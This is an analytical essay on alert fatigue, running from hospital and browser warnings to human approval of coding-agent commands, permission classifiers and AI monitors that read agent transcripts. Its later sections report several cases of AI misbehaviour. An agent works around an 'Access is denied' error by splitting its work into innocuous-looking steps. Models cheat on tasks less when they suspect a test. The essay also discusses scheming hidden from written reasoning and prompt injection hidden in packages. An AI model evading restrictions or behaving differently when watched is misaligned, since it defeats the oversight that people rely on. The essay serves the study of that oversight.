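Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded. Their data therefore show that nurses had reason to discount alarms and many chances to habituate to them, but not that they did either. The share of false alarms also depends on which alarms a study includes and how it defines "false". *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study in which only 15% of alarms were false.

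In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), observers did record how nurses responded to intensive-care alarms. The nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of them, which means they silenced, ignored or switched off an alarm without investigating its cause, or responded late. The share fell to 53% after the hospital introduced a manual on managing alarms. This is direct evidence of weak responses, but not of their cause. A nurse who silences an alarm because the patient is visibly brushing their teeth, for example, may be making a sound judgement.

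The same difficulty affects research on wearable monitors for hospital patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of their alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or disabled them. The review attributes this to both the volume of alerts and their low accuracy, which usually occur together in hospitals.

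### Reminders and drug alerts

Medical records software offers a better test, because it logs each alert and what the doctor did next. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used such logs to compare two explanations, overload and habituation (which they call desensitisation). They followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York for three and a half years. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about allergies or drug interactions.

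Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinicians would accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. But clinicians who saw more patients, or had more visits in a year, were no less likely to accept reminders.

Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as overload from complex work and uninformative alerts. Discounting fits the finding on repeats at least as well, since a doctor who has already considered a reminder learns little from seeing it again. Clinicians rejected 88% of repeats when they had rejected the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. The finding on reminders per visit is harder to interpret, because sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave doctors less time to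 deal with them. The yearly number of visits is also a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't show how rushed a doctor was when an alert appeared.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence on the effect of message volume. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week lowered their odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation because the study followed only six reminders. Clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been used to reminders before the new ones were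 introduced.

Other studies disagree about whether responses decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found no decline. These alerts warn that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers, and clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them every year from 2020 to 2024.

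The same data show a sign of discounting. Clinicians accepted 40% of the painkiller alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before. The published counts imply that they accepted 912 of the other 949, or 96%. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely was at less risk. People who had stopped noticing the alert would not have treated the two sets of alerts so differently.

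### Why an override is not always an error

Doctors override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug interactions and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Whether this is too high depends on how many of the warnings called for a change. If only 10% did, a doctor who judged every case perfectly would override 90%.

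Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert. They may plan to monitor the patient, or there may be no suitable alternative drug. The patient may also have tolerated the drug before, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records of earlier doses to identify allergy alerts that are false for this reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In the studies that judged the overrides, experts considered between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

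These ranges are too wide to show whether doctors generally override alerts appropriately. For drug interactions alone, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences between the studies, since hospitals use different alerts and experts apply different criteria. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to more than 90%. Doctors do make serious mistakes in some hospitals, but the override rate alone isn't enough to identify them. Similarly, a high approval rate for an AI agent's commands doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them.

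Acceptance can also be a misleading measure of attention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) counted an alert as overridden, rather than accepted, if the doctor withdrew the order and then placed the same one within 48 hours, because many doctors did this. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. But a mandatory alert may block the order, so its high rate is weak evidence that doctors paid attention to it.

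Removing bad alerts can lower the override rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after managers retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. The hospital would have saved the pharmacists time, but the lower rate would not show that they were reading the remaining alerts more carefully.

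Ray and colleagues propose a better measure of alert fatigue, which is a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Experts would have to judge individual responses, and only three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. Even this measure would not distinguish habituation from discounting. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts.

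### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users about potentially dangerous sites. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's, although many security experts had assumed that users ignore browser warnings. Warnings about a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove its identity, were less effective, and users continued past 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

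The difference between the types of warning is consistent with discounting, because certificate warnings often result from a mistake by the site's owner, which gives users more reason to doubt them than a warning about malicious software. Discounting is a less plausible explanation for the gap between the browsers, since both browsers' warnings concerned the same kind of problem. The warnings had different designs, and Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, so its users saw fewer repeats. That could have reduced habituation. It would also have lowered the measured rate even if users were just as attentive, because a Chrome user who returned to the same site ten times could add ten click-throughs to the data.

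Brain imaging isolates habituation more clearly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings in a scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second viewing, but it dropped less for "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance changed each time.

Vance and colleagues followed this with *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), which combined brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week but partly recovered overnight, as expected with habituation. As before, changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. The researchers also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings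 less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

This is the strongest evidence that habituation affects behaviour, because changing a warning's appearance does not make it more accurate. It also indicates that changing the design can help, at least for three weeks, though the novelty might wear off over months or years. Making flags more noticeable also helps little if they are usually wrong, because people will give more attention to false flags and may still learn to discount them.

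### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, casualty records don't show whether people ignored warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis did not account for.

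Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no such relationship. Respondents who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter.

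In both surveys, residents' beliefs about the share of false alarms were unrelated to the actual share in their county. This is a problem for the discounting explanation, because people cannot consciously adjust to a rate they don't know. They might still react to a recent false alarm they remember, or take their cue from neighbours and local broadcasters.

Even people who knew the rate would have good reason to take shelter if the harm this prevented in a real tornado was more than four times the inconvenience of going to the basement. Residents also receive few warnings in a year, so they have little chance to habituate or to learn how reliable the warnings are. A reviewer who handles hundreds of flags a day, and soon finds that most are false, is in a situation much more like that of Bliss and colleagues' students.

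## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions still read the requests?

A developer who supervises a coding agent by hand gets a steady stream of flags, most of them probably about harmless actions. At each step, a language model proposes a small action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and the software around the model checks it against a set of permission rules. In Claude Code's manual mode, most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network then wait for the user's approval, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. The model receives the result and proposes the next step.

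Fixing one bug may take several edits and test runs, each with its own approval request. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the point of a faster tool.

### What the approval rates show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex. But a high approval rate, like a high override rate among doctors, is compatible with careful review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, most of the 3% that users refused would have been harmless commands they refused for other reasons.

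The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, possibly because users became less careful or because newer models proposed fewer unwanted commands. Some users also switched to auto mode in those months, so the two figures may describe different commands and different people.

Anthropic also compares requests with plans. Claude Code can research a task and present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent. But many of these rejections are probably requests for a revision, because a plan gives users more to object to than a single command does, and the option for rejecting one is labeled "No, keep planning" and prompts the user to say what should change.

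Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they interrupt their agents. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, which 65% reported. Only 34% had interrupted because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction more clearly than a command does, so users could reject far more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

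The 97% covers only the requests that users still saw, and many users have arranged to see fewer. An allow-rule tells Claude Code to run a certain kind of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Some of these rules remove nearly all protection. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which can delete or upload files just as a shell command can. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with a practically unlimited rule could be about 48% or about 24%. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

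Surveys suggest that developers read some requests closely and approve others with little thought. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so the carelessness may be partly selective.

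Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For each kind, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to approve actions this way (61% compared with 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), even after controlling for how much each developer used agents.

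These surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Reading selectively would be sensible if developers noticed the dangerous requests.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people still read an AI agent's requests before approving them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment that the researchers had set up. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them in a coding study, but not what the evaluation measured.

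The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier judges each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
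| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

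Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation or tiredness could explain this decline, but the decline accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, avoiding about 36 of the 910 misses. The decline could matter more in a working day with hundreds of requests, because most would come after the fiftieth.

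Even the size of the decline is uncertain. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the late swaps may have gone to less careful people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers timed the swaps. But the testers may also have learned to click through requests long before the study, in which case the 17% would already include some effect of repetition.

### Why the testers missed so much from the start

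One likely reason is the low-prevalence effect, since each session had a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The testers also were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approves a destructive command in a disposable environment may be judging the stakes reasonably, and might refuse the same command at work. But deadlines at work could make people less careful. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

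Some testers may not have recognised the danger. The article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers", and it doesn't report their experience with shell commands. It also doesn't report how often they refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate how informative their refusals were. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

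Participants did much better in a study with a different design. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Others blocked 53.9% and saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight of the required actions. Showing people fewer requests therefore brought no visible benefit, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

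A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 81% of the rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. Overall, the group blocked only 40% of the seven unrequested actions.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, and 39% of the actions were out of bounds, compared with one in a whole session in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants might also approve an unrequested purchase because they wanted it, so the two studies measured different things. Still, Yan's result makes it unlikely that people approve whatever a request contains.

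Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment when announcing that auto mode would become the default, which is a reason to want a replication, especially one in which developers work on their own projects. But sampling error can't explain a catch rate as low as 13.6% among 1,053 people, and the design would need very large flaws for that result to indicate careful reading.

### How auto mode replaces the requests

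Auto mode began as a preview in March 2026 and became the default on several plans in August. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Actions that only read files run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions go to the classifier. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to let any program run.

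The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. In tests that Anthropic published in March, it missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Adding it reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly flagged to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The test was small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

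In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic described the 17% as "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

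When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and 20 would take 5,000 actions on average. False blocks probably cluster, since an agent may retry a similar command, but the user still has far more reason to read a request that follows repeated blocks than an ordinary one.

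### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

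These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Flag rates could easily differ in this way, because a session in which auto mode blocks a dangerous command might still look alarming enough to be flagged. That would add harmless sessions to auto mode's flagged total and lower its percentage.

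Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them in March to keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more of the work that could cause serious harm. Some of the harm may also have come from commands that an allow-rule let through without anyone approving them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode itself reduces harm.

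### Independent tests of the classifier

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher error rates when a user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, that didn't make clear exactly which items it could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope, partly because 37% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which were never sent to the classifier. Of the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

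In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Codex's checker missed 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions with and without a sentence stating which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The table shows how that sentence affected Claude Code's results.

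| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Unauthorised or dangerous actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 83% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 30% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 33% | 42% | 0.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 92% | 2% | about 50 |

On the vague requests, a block gave the user essentially no information about whether the action was out of scope. The last two rows are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the classifier's verdicts on them varied between runs, so the ratios are approximate. But the improvement was large and appeared in all three products.

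The tests don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they measure a different task. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so no checker could have known it. The user often would, which is an advantage over any classifier, but only if the user reads the request. Stating the scope at the start may be more reliable. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Reviewing a plan is a natural time for users to set such limits.

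Some dangers don't appear in the request. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in an August 2026 blog post that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour. He was less convinced by Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious package whose instructions look like a normal step in running a project's tests, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

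In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied commands of this kind. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but it runs whatever instructions the project contains, and those could delete the source code instead. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. The wording alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so reading it carefully would not help a developer tell the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones.

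Six existing systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, allowed harm in at least 35% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' system runs each command in an isolated environment, gives an AI approver a short report of what changed, and undoes the command if the approver blocks it. It allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of their harmless counterparts. Similar reports might help human reviewers, but the researchers tested them only with an AI approver.

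## How informative are the flags raised by monitors that read AI reasoning and actions?

Companies that run many AI agents can't ask a person to approve every action, so they use other AI models to read what the agents did and flag a small share of it for people to review. These monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that AI developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Reviewers see only what the monitors flag, so they usually won't learn of anything the monitors miss.

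### From transcript to flag

A monitor works from a transcript, the record of one run. The transcript contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls (commands and other actions sent to outside software) and their results. It may also contain the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describe monitors that read the actions, the chain of thought or both. A detection can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

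In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents by reviewing each session after it ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought. Within 30 minutes, it gave the session a category and a severity level, and it sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. This monitor could only report what had already happened, whereas Claude Code's auto mode judges an action before it runs. OpenAI hoped that faster reviews would eventually allow it to check actions in advance.

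Reading the whole transcript helps because some misbehaviour doesn't show in any single action. OpenAI described an agent that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, at one point splitting its work into steps so small that none looked obviously wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction.

Reading the chain of thought helps a monitor when an action could have an innocent or a bad purpose. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and its reasoning may show which. How much this helps in practice is uncertain. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had an AI grader estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in chats. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it, a difference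 that could be due to chance. The chain of thought may matter more in long agent runs, where there are more actions to interpret.

A monitor that reads reasoning also depends on the agent writing down its real reasons. Taylor and colleagues have tracked several properties that make AI agents easy to monitor, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs

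By March 2026 OpenAI had used its monitor for five months on tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because employees were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own plan.

If "tens of millions" means between 20 million and 100 million, the flag rate for moderate alerts was between 0.001% and 0.005%, or at most one run in 20,000. Over five months, that is about seven alerts a day. A small team could read each one carefully, which was impossible for the nine people at the Illinois security centre, who received 13,800 alerts a day.

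The flag rate doesn't measure precision, which is the share of the 1,000 alerts that turned out to be real. The deliberate tests make the flag rate even harder to interpret. Suppose 600 of the alerts came from tests and were all correct, and reviewers confirmed 40 of the other 400. Precision would be 64% overall but only 10% for ordinary work, and the 10% figure is what matters to a reviewer who opens an alert about a colleague's agent.

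The miss rate doesn't follow either, because it depends on the runs that nobody reviewed. Suppose all 1,000 alerts were real but the monitor had missed another 9,000 real cases among 20 million runs. Its true positive rate would be 10%. But only about one unflagged run in 2,200 would contain a problem, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random unflagged runs would probably find none.

The absence of highest-level alerts has the same weakness. If the monitor recognised every case of scheming, zero alerts would mean no cases. But if it recognised only one in ten, there could have been nearly 30 cases (at 95% confidence), and if it recognised one in a hundred, nearly 300. Scheming is also the behaviour an agent would have most reason to leave out of its written reasoning.

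OpenAI offered some evidence that its monitor misses little. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, along with some that nobody had reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20 reports, a monitor that missed 14% of such cases could still have caught them all by luck. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The company acknowledged it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

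The alerts were still useful. The "Access is denied" case led OpenAI to rewrite the instructions that had encouraged the agent's behaviour, and similar incidents then became less frequent. One correct alert can reveal a fault that affects thousands of runs, so a monitor may be worth having even if its precision and miss rate are unknown.

Anthropic has also used monitors to search old records for a particular kind of event. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had got into outside computer systems during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

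A flag from the first scan was almost worthless as a warning of a serious incident, since there were only four incidents among 9.2 million flags. But the scan reduced the material 52-fold, and a model read what remained, so no person had to deal with the false flags. The four known incidents also provided a weak check on misses. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and these four all had the same cause and came from tests built by the same partner.

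In an earlier search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed one of the four incidents because that incident's transcripts weren't among them. A monitor's miss rate on the transcripts it reads doesn't count incidents in transcripts it never receives. For this reason, monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test separately whether monitors cover every setting in which a developer runs agents, whether they would detect an agent that went rogue, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted.

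### When the flagged behaviour becomes normal

A monitor's flags can be accurate but uninformative when the behaviour it detects has become normal. This has happened with a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested. Before a release, evaluators put a model into invented situations where it could misbehave. A model that suspects a test may behave better than in real use, so evaluators have monitors search its reasoning for remarks about tests. While such remarks are rare, evaluators can pick out the affected runs and examine them.

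In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When remarks about being tested are this common, finding one in a run can raise the probability of anything else about that run by at most about 4% of its former value.

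A made-up example shows how flags can become uninformative. Suppose evaluators want to find the 10% of runs in which a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. An older model mentions that it may be in a test in 30% of those runs and 3% of the others. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and suspicion changed the behaviour in 53% of flagged runs. A newer model mentions this possibility in all of those runs and 95.6% of the others. The monitor now flags 96% of runs, the likelihood ratio is 1.05, and suspicion changed the behaviour in 10.4% of flagged runs, barely above the base rate. The monitor catches every remark in both cases, but the newer model nearly always makes the remark, whether or not the suspicion affects its behaviour.

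The 96% could still be an accurate flag if suspicion changed the model's behaviour in almost every run, but the evidence on whether suspicion has any effect is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites several experiments on different models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing remarks expressing suspicion in their reasoning, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of openly available models.

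The effect may be growing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described giving two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat. One version of the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% of runs to 53%, but cheating by the newer Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also have a stronger effect than leaving it uncertain. But if a fall of this size is typical of newer models, tests that they recognise could make them look several times safer than they are.

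### Recovering information from a saturated flag

The 4% of runs without a flag may be more informative than the other 96%. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in 19 of the 960 flagged for a remark about tests (2%) and in 4 of the 40 without a flag (10%). This would suggest that suspicion was suppressing misbehaviour. With only 40 unflagged runs, though, the true rate of misbehaviour among them could be from 3% to 24%. The evaluator would need about 10,000 runs in total to narrow that range to between 7% and 13%.

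The unflagged runs may also differ in other ways. If most of them came from short, simple tasks, the tasks could explain the difference in behaviour. Comparing repeated runs of the same task would remove this problem. Evaluators could also identify which tasks produced the 4%, since those are presumably the most realistic, and build more tests like them.

A model may suspect a test without writing so. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did this in about 29% of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic's researchers detected this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Suppose that the model had unwritten suspicions in 30 of the 40 silent runs and suspected nothing in the other 10, and that these 10 were the only unsuspecting runs among the 1,000. A silent run would then have a 25% chance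 of being unsuspecting, compared with 1% for a run picked at random. Silence would be strong evidence that the model suspected nothing, even though it would still have been suspicious in most silent runs.

Evaluators can also grade the strength of the suspicion. The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated, so it could include runs in which it dismissed the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a finer measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity connects the suspicion to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

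A flag on 43% of runs can multiply the probability of what it is meant to detect by at most 2.3, so it can be far more informative than a flag on 96%. The two percentages come from different tests and different methods, so they can't simply be combined. As cheema objects, the 43% also doesn't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Someone deciding how far to trust a safety test needs to know both.

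A third approach is to compare tests with real use. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using AI monitors to read both test transcripts and ChatGPT conversations.

| What the monitor found | Share of test transcripts | Share of real conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript looked like a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 18–19 |
| The model stated that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | 67–1,489 |
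| The model reasoned about who was overseeing it | 62–76% | 0.12% | 516–634 |

The first row covers all the tests, and the other two cover only tests for misaligned behaviour such as scheming and cheating. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for whether a transcript comes from a test. The flag for reasoning about oversight could do little to separate one test run from another, because a flag raised on 76% of runs can multiply a probability by at most 1.3. But the same flag separates tests from real conversations with a likelihood ratio of more than 500.

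Evaluators already know which transcripts come from tests, but they can use the ratio to judge the test as a whole. If a model reasons about oversight 500 times as often in tests as in real use, the model is evidently responding to something unusual in the tests, and its behaviour in them may not carry over. If it did so equally often in both, the remarks would be a habit and no reason to distrust the tests. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 could in principle fit either case, and a figure from real use would show which.

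*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same method to a model called Beam. In the report's safety tests, Beam said it suspected a test about as often as it normally did in real use, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Beam's developers caution that a lack of such remarks isn't evidence that a model is unaware of a test.

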